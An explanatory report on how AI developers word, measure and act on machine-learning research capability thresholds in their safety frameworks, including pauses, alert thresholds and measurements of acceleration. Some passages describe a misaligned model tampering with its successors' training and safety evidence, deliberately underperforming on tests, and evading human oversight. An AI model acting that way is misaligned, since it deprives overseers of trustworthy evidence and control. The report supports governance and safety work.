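# Machine-learning research capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, and how they can pause a deployment

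## What an ML R&D threshold is for

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer links dangerous capabilities of its models to safeguards and to decisions about whether to proceed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Most of the capabilities in these policies are ones a person could use directly to harm others, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating attacks on computer networks. Machine-learning research, the work of building and improving AI systems, is different because a model that does it well does not harm anyone by doing so. The machine-learning research and development (ML R&D) threshold is the level of ability to do that research, or speed it up, at which a developer has committed to act. OpenAI calls this category "AI self-improvement", and Anthropic calls it "AI R&D".

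According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its own version of the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected of future models, not on what current models had done.

### The if-then form

The frameworks share a pattern that Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment if necessary. The commitment can make the delay explicit by naming the activity that must wait, Z, so that if a model can do X, Y must be in place before Z. For biological weapons, X might be the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree, Y filters that catch such requests and protection against theft of the model, and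 Z the model's public release.

If-then commitments are attractive because a developer can agree to an expensive precaution long before anyone needs it, and pays for it only if the capability appears. Companies and governments wanted a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

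The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include the large American developers, separates two judgements that a developer makes in sequence. The developer first decides whether the model could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it could, the developer then decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to deploy the model or train it further. A pause falls between the two judgements, when the developer has found that the model could enable extreme harm but has not established that the safeguards are sufficient.

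METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promised in it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which it has since described as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning its response. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with machine-learning research as one of its four original domains.

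In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced the commitments on 21 May in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories agreed to explain when a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

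*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies listed automated AI research as a threat they covered. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, though the developer still writes the thresholds.

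### Why research ability has a threshold of its own

Some companies have no ML R&D threshold. METR notes that Meta treats automated AI research as something that might enhance a model's other capabilities, and accounts for it when testing for those. A reasonable argument for this is that if the eventual harm always comes through a weapon or a cyberattack, thresholds for those should catch it.

Thresholds for other risk categories work only while there is time between seeing a capability approach and needing the safeguard. A model's ability to do machine-learning research can shorten that time for every category at once. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore describes this ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor", one that may reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. The frameworks describe three ways this could lead to harm.

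The plainest reason for an ML R&D threshold is that faster AI research could bring other dangerous capabilities before their safeguards are ready. Suppose a developer expects its models to become dangerous cyberattackers in eighteen months and needs twelve months to prepare. If AI then doubles the pace of progress, the capability arrives in nine months and the safeguards come three months late, even though nobody worked on cyberattacks in particular. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this reason, warning that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that government rules may not keep up with systems that improve themselves. By September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem had arrived. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that investing in risk prevention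 was no longer enough by itself, and that developers had to improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

A second danger is that the model doing the research may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model has many more chances to do lasting damage inside an AI company, where it may write training code, choose data and run tests, than in a customer's chat window. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems with the opportunity to manipulate how the company trains and deploys their successors, and also the evidence it uses to assess their safety. Tampering with the evidence is the worse of the two, because developers normally protect themselves against a bad successor by testing it, and the misaligned model may be helping to run the tests. Anthropic therefore recommends that at this level of capability analysts consider carefully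 whether AI systems have manipulated much of their key evidence. The seriousness of this danger depends on the inclinations of actual models as well as their skill, and scores on research benchmarks don't measure inclinations.

The remaining route is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals the weights of a model capable of AI research can put many copies of it to work. Google relied on this argument in 2024, when it warned in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that a model able to automate the whole research process could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach capabilities beyond all the others on its list. Google mentioned misaligned AI there only under future work. It now treats research ability and misalignment together, but theft still shapes its security advice. It recommends stricter protection for models that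 have substantially accelerated AI progress than for models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and stricter protection still for models that can replace its research teams.

Google also gives a reason not to exaggerate the danger of theft. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief than they seem. The thief would also need the computers.

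### The case that faster research helps safety

Anything that speeds up AI research may also speed up AI safety research. Before turning to the dangers, Amazon's framework notes that automated research could hasten capabilities "critical for solving global challenges". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defence against careless or malicious AI, if people direct them well. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

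The disagreement is about whether safety work speeds up as much as capability work does. Some of it plausibly will, since models can search for security holes and read through logs on a scale that no human staff could match. Other parts take time that better models don't shorten. Anthropic gives an outside reviewer thirty days to comment on one of its risk reports, and legislatures won't pass laws faster when a lab's software improves. Safety research by a model that may be misaligned is also useful only to the extent that other people or systems can check it.

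Someone also has to decide how to divide the extra research effort between capabilities and safety, because a sensible split will not happen automatically. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves suggest that Anthropic did not expect acceleration to take care of safety by itself.

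So the objection is strong against a rule that would keep a capable model from all work inside the company, but much weaker against one that lets a new model start on security and alignment immediately and on building more powerful successors only later. The problem with the milder rule is that the two kinds of work overlap. For example, a tool that finds bugs in training code helps with both.

### What a pause can stop

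"Pause" can mean halting external deployment (making a model available to people outside the developer), internal deployment (using it within the developer, including for the developer's own AI research), or training (producing the model or a stronger version of it).

Halting external deployment prevents most of the harm that a biological-weapons threshold is meant to address, because the feared user is a member of the public. With an ML R&D threshold, the same halt stops outsiders from using the model to build AI systems, but the developer's researchers can still use it, and they are the people best placed to turn it into faster progress. Halting internal deployment prevents that acceleration and removes a misaligned model's opportunity to tamper with its successors. Halting training prevents the creation of a stronger model, so there are no stronger weights to steal, but existing models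 stay in use.

The frameworks reflect some of this. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, but for research ability it also requires safeguards before what it calls high-risk internal deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that recent events had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training.

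Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 affected all three activities, which are easy to confuse. The company had halted external deployment by pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also halted training by putting off the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. And it would try out a restriction on internal deployment for one purpose, a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using that model for research on the capabilities of later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nolan's article has a headline about a pause on release but is mostly about the delay to training.

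### The alert threshold

Developers test their models at intervals, so a model can cross a threshold between tests. An alert threshold guards against this by giving an earlier warning. A model that reaches it might acquire the dangerous capability before the next test, but does not necessarily have it yet.

In 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning (the further training that follows pretraining). It would make its early-warning tests easy enough that a model was sure to pass them before it came within one interval of the real threshold. A model that failed must therefore be more than one interval away, and Google could wait until the next round to test it again. If a model passed before the matching safeguards were ready,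 Google would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. Under the current version of the framework, an alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which may include moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the real one.

It is hard to know how large the safety margin is. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer, but in October 2024 the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It also said that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests only that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research may be sensible.

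AI's ability to do research makes the margin even harder to set, because it changes how quickly the developer uses it up. If effective compute grows sixfold in a year, a sixfold margin lasts a year. If AI then doubles the rate of progress, the same margin lasts six months. A developer that kept its old testing schedule would be relying on a margin that lasts half as long, for biology and cyberattacks as well as research ability. Google allows for this by reserving the right to test more often or move its alert thresholds when progress speeds up.

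### The order of the work

A developer that intends to use an ML R&D threshold has five tasks, each of which depends on the one before. It has to word the threshold so that two informed people would agree on what counts as crossing it. It has to measure its models, and its own rate of progress, against that wording. Someone with authority must then make a determination, a formal ruling on whether the threshold has been reached, usually from evidence that leaves room for argument. The developer has to act on the ruling by putting safeguards in place or by halting external deployment, internal deployment or training, and it has to say which of these it is doing. Finally, it needs a resume condition, which states what it must show before the halted activity may restart. This condition is best written before the pause begins, when nobody is under pressure to meet a launch date.

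## Wording the threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind word the ML R&D threshold differently. They disagree about whether to measure what a model can do or how fast progress is, which years to compare with, and whether cost matters. However good a developer's tests are, these choices can shift the date when it has to act by a year or more.

### The wordings in force

OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three, dating from 15 April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would change its framework, but *Path to Astra* (2026), which it published in September, still linked to the 2025 version. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied OpenAI's November models, still has a section on tests for the "High" level of self-improvement. Google DeepMind announced the third version of its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), and version 3.1 followed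 on 17 April 2026. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Developer and level | What meets it | Compared with | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the usual time, sustainably for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | None |
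| Anthropic | Models could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, or the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason | For the doubling, both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate on record without significant AI help | For substitution, within a factor of five |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of a model in AI development has substantially accelerated AI progress | "Historical rates" | None |
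| Google, automation level 1 | A model can do all the work of any Google research team that is improving AI capabilities | The team itself | Roughly the same as the team, all costs included |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of the two conditions. OpenAI calls the superhuman research scientist a leading indicator, meaning that it appears before the feared effect. The faster generational improvement is a lagging indicator, which appears only after the effect has begun. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, and a step of that size would have to take about four weeks.

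Anthropic's threshold formally covers automated research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, a field that probably suits its models best and is easier to assess.

Like Meta, xAI set no threshold for research ability in its 2025 framework. Amazon and Microsoft each set one, though in less detail. Amazon described a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft listed AI research among the expert-level tasks in a broader category for autonomy.

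### Anthropic's five wordings

Anthropic has worded its threshold five ways in less than two years. Its original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. It saw a danger in faster progress, and also thought such systems might give early warning of automated research in other fields.

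Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Version 2.2, two months later, kept both levels and changed only a security requirement.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced both levels with a single threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

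Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold just as models came close to it, which may look suspicious. But the threshold may also have been a poor sign of danger, because a company could automate its most junior work without changing its overall pace much. Anthropic could have addressed the suspicion by continuing to apply the old wording alongside the new for a while.

Readers then found that the new phrase could mean AI that doubled either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, version 3.1 specified the rate of progress, which is a much more demanding threshold.

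Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means growing 81-fold in one year. If the company's computing power still only triples in that year, its algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3). AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Doubling researchers' productivity probably wouldn't be enough, since twice the research effort does not reliably produce twice the progress.

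Version 3.4, in July, dealt with a harder case. Suppose a growing scarcity of good ideas would have halved the rate of AI progress, but AI research tools doubled it, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because if the slowdown kept offsetting the help from AI, there would be good reason to expect the trend to continue, not accelerate. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI in a loop that speeds itself up), and says this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

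This decision is sensible if the only worry is runaway acceleration. It is less reassuring about misalignment, because a company in this position depends on AI for half its progress and gives its models plenty of opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic covers that danger with a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, so the narrower wording is acceptable only as long as the other threshold is in place. The rate of progress could also double with little warning if a new data centre removed the shortage that was holding it back.

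### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

The main advantage of a threshold about replacing workers is that a developer can test whether a model could replace a researcher before using it for research. The main problem is the word "fully". Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work on a project almost instantly, and people do the rest at their normal speed. The project now takes a fifth of the time, which is the speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, although AI can't yet do the whole job. The last few tasks that only people can do may keep a model below the threshold long after its effects have become dramatic.

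Conversely, if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, a company could replace all of them with AI and hardly speed up its research.

Measuring progress itself avoids both problems, but makes it harder to identify the cause, because a company also speeds up when it hires people or buys more chips. Anthropic therefore asks whether automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, but I think a higher one would be a mistake, since nobody can rerun the year without AI. Google's acceleration level requires that the model's use resulted in faster progress, but doesn't set a standard of proof.

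Each approach misses cases that the other catches, so OpenAI and Anthropic join them with an "or". Google has a separate level for each. Its automation level is ambiguous because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. A model reaches the level on the first reading when it can replace the team with the easiest work, but on the second only when it can replace the team with the hardest. Anthropic's phrase, "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", has only one meaning.

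OpenAI's High level is based on uplift, which is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. A company can estimate uplift before it can detect a change in overall progress. But uplift varies between researchers. Someone with many programs to write gains far more than someone waiting for a computer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the level "not too high", arguing that models below it aren't frightening in this category.

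All three developers use their own staff or their own progress as a measure. Google has a good argument for this. With biological weapons, an outsider might work harder than the developer to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, so the developer has to test cautiously. Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so its own experience is reasonable evidence of what its models can do. But outsiders can't see most of this evidence, and two companies could reach different conclusions about equally capable models because their staff or working methods differ.

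### One model or the whole system

Developers release models one at a time, so a separate threshold for each model is a natural choice. OpenAI rates its models individually, and it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), though it launched the two together.

Research groups use several models at once, along with software that gives the models tools and divides up their work. Google therefore tries to test its models with the kind of software and computing power they would have in actual use.

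Judging each model separately can hide a large combined effect. Suppose three successive models each increase the pace of research by 30 percent over the one before. Together they multiply it by 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, although none comes close to doubling it alone. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the combined effect of all its AI systems against a fixed starting point. It then has to decide which models the consequences apply to, because a combined measurement does not identify a particular model to hold back.

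### Which years to compare with

A fixed baseline also keeps fast progress from seeming normal. If a developer compares each year only with the one before, the pace can rise by half every year without ever counting as doubled, even though after four years it is more than five times what it was at the start.

The choice of baseline years can matter as much as the multiple. Suppose progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024. A threshold of twice the average would then require a pace only a third faster than that of 2024, while a threshold of five times the 2024 pace would require 7.5 times the average. Choosing a slower baseline period makes the threshold trigger earlier but increases the risk of false alarms.

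OpenAI's 2024 baseline is simple, and its staff can remember what work was like then. Anthropic started with 2018 to 2024, but now uses the fastest rate of progress it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It requires progress to be twice as fast as it would expect without that help. The new baseline stops Anthropic from declaring the threshold met just because progress has recovered from a slow patch. It also makes the threshold harder to meet, and leaves room for argument about when AI's help became significant. Google's "historical rates" could mean almost any period, and "substantially" could mean almost any increase.

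### What the work may cost

Google and Anthropic include a cost condition in their thresholds because an AI system that could do a researcher's job for a thousand times the salary wouldn't speed up a company's research much. Google requires the system to cost roughly the same as human researchers, while Anthropic counts a system that costs up to five times as much as its staff.

Anthropic's limit gives an earlier warning. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold each year, a system that costs five times as much as a human team will match the team's cost about eight months later. The developer can use those months to prepare safeguards. A drafter could also account for speed, since a developer in a race might pay ten times as much for work that takes a tenth of the time.

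OpenAI's criterion of a superhuman research scientist includes no cost condition, so a model could reach the Critical level while still too expensive to use widely. This is an advantage if the aim is to act early.

### The arithmetic of a lagging indicator

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months". If "several" means seven, the developer would not have to act until there had been as much progress as in 35 months at the 2024 pace (5 × 7). That is about seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3, the example OpenAI gives.

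A different reading of "several" changes the answer considerably. Three months would give 15 months of progress, and twelve would give 60.

The real total would probably be larger, because the pace is unlikely to jump from one to five overnight. If it rose steadily over a year, it would average three times the old pace, giving 36 months of progress in that year. Adding the 35 months of progress that follow brings the total to 71 months, or nearly six years of progress in nineteen months. The company would need more time to collect the evidence and rule on it.

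A lower multiple helps, but it helps less if the developer needs longer to confirm that progress has reached it. A year at twice the old pace gives 24 months of progress, about as much as five months at five times the old pace.

Lagging indicators are still useful. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of its research ability, which is called sandbagging and is among the problems OpenAI says it is studying. It can't so easily hide that the company is producing each new generation of models in a month. Waiting several months to see whether that pace lasts also prevents a single lucky release from stopping development.

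Anthropic avoids much of the delay by counting a doubling that it has observed or expects. Its November 2026 announcement to investors relied on an expected doubling. Relying on expectation lets Anthropic act earlier, but it makes the ruling a forecast, which people can dispute more easily than a measurement. Google's acceleration level instead requires that a model has already been used to speed up development, so a new model that nobody has used yet cannot reach it, however capable it is. Google relies on its alert thresholds for an earlier warning.

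### One level or two

With two levels, a developer can start on expensive preparations before it has to decide whether to stop. OpenAI says this is the purpose of its High level. It thinks reaching High may mean self-improvement is beginning to accelerate, and by then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require.

The extra level also creates more work and more room for dispute. The developer needs separate tests for it, and the lower level may be harder to judge, as Anthropic found with entry-level research. Anthropic now has one threshold with two alternative conditions, but says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would call for milder precautions.

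A model could reach Google's two research levels in either order, because a company might speed up greatly without fully automating any team, or automate a team without speeding up. Below them, Google has added a level based on stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to get around basic oversight and to understand its own situation. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control if no further safeguards were added. This lets Google respond to the danger of misalignment before its models are good enough at research to reach the other levels.

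### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical level comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI is left to judge itself.

On lateness, the post takes "several months" to mean six and concludes that roughly three years of progress would pass first. Six months at five times the pace is two and a half years of progress, but the post also makes the generous assumption that the pace jumps straight to five times and stays there. According to the post, the leading indicator doesn't solve the problem, because by the time a model is better at AI research than the best humans, it is too late to act early.

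The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two releases are equally large steps, or give a test for a superhuman research scientist. Yet OpenAI says that a risk belongs among its tracked categories only if tests can closely follow the potential for harm.

The post also points to the uncertainty in existing measurements. The research group Epoch AI estimates that algorithms take between 4.5 and 14.3 months to double in efficiency, a threefold range for one of the best-measured trends. But this uncertainty counts against a lower multiple even more than against OpenAI's fivefold one. A twofold change is harder to detect than a fivefold change when the measurement is uncertain by a factor of three, so a threshold that comes earlier may also be harder to measure.

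The post therefore proposes a different kind of measure. Developers would halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, and an independent body would rule on whether it has. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The threshold is two months because that is about how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The post acknowledges that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

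Testers can apply this threshold to a single model before deployment, and an outsider can check the result. But "two months" needs a precise unit, because it could mean about 330 hours of working time or about 1,460 hours of calendar time. If time horizons double every three and a half months, as the post assumes, the lower figure would give more than seven months of extra warning. Testers would also need enough two-month tasks to get a reliable result, and success at such tasks doesn't establish that a company's research has accelerated.

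OpenAI's wording is more defensible than the post allows. Either indicator is enough to meet the threshold, so the 35 months of progress accumulate only if OpenAI fails to recognise a superhuman research scientist when it has one. The High level is supposed to have prompted preparations before then. Because the Critical level calls for a halt to further development, OpenAI also has reason to want strong evidence that it has been reached. These points justify keeping a demanding lagging indicator as a backstop, but this approach relies heavily on the leading indicator, which OpenAI has described in only a few words.

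The post notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin independent assessments of alignment, safeguards and monitoring inside the company. These assessments substantially increase outside scrutiny, but they don't give an independent body the authority to rule on self-improvement.

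### A checklist for judging a wording

Most weaknesses in a threshold come to light when a reader applies it to imaginary cases before a real one arrives. These questions cover the cases that have caused trouble so far:

1. What observation would convince both a supporter and a critic of the developer that a model had crossed the threshold? What would convince them that it had not?
2. Are there numbers for the size of the speed-up, how long it must last, the baseline period and any cost limit? Words such as "several" and "substantially" leave the developer to choose the number later.
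3. How much progress would take place before the developer had to act? Multiply the pace by the required duration, then add the progress made while the pace was rising and while the company was reaching a decision.
4. If AI did nine-tenths of the research and people did the rest, would that count?
5. Would several models count if they doubled the pace together but not separately?
6. What happens if AI doubles the rate of progress while something else halves it? If this does not count, another threshold should cover the danger of sabotage.
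7. Could the developer reach the same speed by hiring more people or buying more computers, and how would it tell the difference?
8. Can the developer apply at least one condition to a new model before using it widely for its own research?
9. If the wording has changed, would the newest model have crossed the old threshold? The developer should publish the answer along with its reason for the change.

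## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI progress

Acceleration is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a baseline period:

acceleration = progress per year now ÷ progress per year in the baseline period

If a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, progress has accelerated by a factor of 2. To calculate this factor, the developer has to choose a scale and fit a rate to a few models released at irregular intervals. It then has to decide how much of any change AI caused. The frameworks leave most of these choices open, and in 2026 defensible choices produced estimates from 1.1 to 7.1.

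### From scores to a rate

A single benchmark is no use for this, because models soon get nearly full marks on it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method, which comes from exam design, estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can have a score without taking every test.

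To find the rate, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that had the top score when they came out. Scores rose by 6 points a year across ten models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They rose by 14 points a year, 2.3 times as fast, across thirteen reasoning models released between September 2024 and June 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis also included models from before 2023, dated the change to April 2024, and found that progress was 1.9 times as fast afterward.

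Individual models scatter widely around these trend lines. For June 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicted a top score of 162, with a 90 percent range from 159 to 167. That range spans eight points, or about seven months of progress at the current rate, so one impressive release is weak evidence that the pace has changed.

A one-time jump in scores can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose a developer gains 10 points a year, then releases an unusually large model that scores 8 points above the trend, and afterwards gains 10 points a year again. It gains 18 points in the year of the jump, which looks like a 1.8-fold acceleration, even though its underlying rate is unchanged. Only scores from later models can show whether the rate has changed.

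### Why the yardstick changes the answer

An index has no natural unit, so the step from 150 to 160 may be smaller than the step from 120 to 130. If it is, part of any measured acceleration comes from the scale. The result also depends on the choice of tests. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but that a single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up.

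Pretraining loss avoids the need to choose benchmarks. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way to express this. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and that developers should compare perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

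*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

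The sevenfold ratio doesn't show that OpenAI's overall progress is seven times as fast as it was. The ratio is so large partly because the baseline is so small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models still improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Loss does not measure these gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress.

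The record itself is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into pieces for the model, which can change the score even if ability stays the same. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The tokenizer change came well before February 2026, so it could distort the baseline but would not by itself produce the break. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

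Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A developer could therefore speed up a great deal through reinforcement learning without affecting its loss. METR has been trying to explain the opposite case at OpenAI, where loss broke from its trend but two capability indexes did not. On 5 December, its researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

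The third measure is effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Because effective compute grows multiplicatively, its growth rate has to be measured in logarithms. Going from ninefold to eighteenfold growth a year speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3 (log 18 ÷ log 9). Doubling the rate would require 81-fold growth a year, as in Anthropic's example.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as effective compute grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fifth of the loss that training can still remove. Starting from 1.00, that removable loss falls to 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, in shrinking steps of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall more and more slowly. If one such curve had held for all of OpenAI's models, a fall seven times as steep would require effective compute to grow more than seven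 times as fast. More likely, OpenAI was doing little to improve pretraining in the baseline years, or the curve itself changed.

Effective compute is the metric closest to what Anthropic's framework describes, but it is also the hardest to measure. Researchers have to train models with old and new methods and compare how much computing power each method needs to reach the same result.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

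The most detailed attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up a developer's progress took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

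METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible reasons for this difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

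The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to see how much of the change might be a jump. dprkay found that the points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this fit also includes some acceleration. A factor of 1.63 is less than a doubling, and it is hard to distinguish from 1.9 with only a few data points.

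| What the analyst measured | Baseline period | Later period | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, leading models of all developers | March 2023 to February 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's internal index, its own models | March 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's internal index, with all developers' models | March 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.4 |
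| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 2022 to early 2026 | Since February 2026 | 7.1 |

The change in the first row happened in 2024, when AI systems were too weak to do much research, while the other rows cover the past year.
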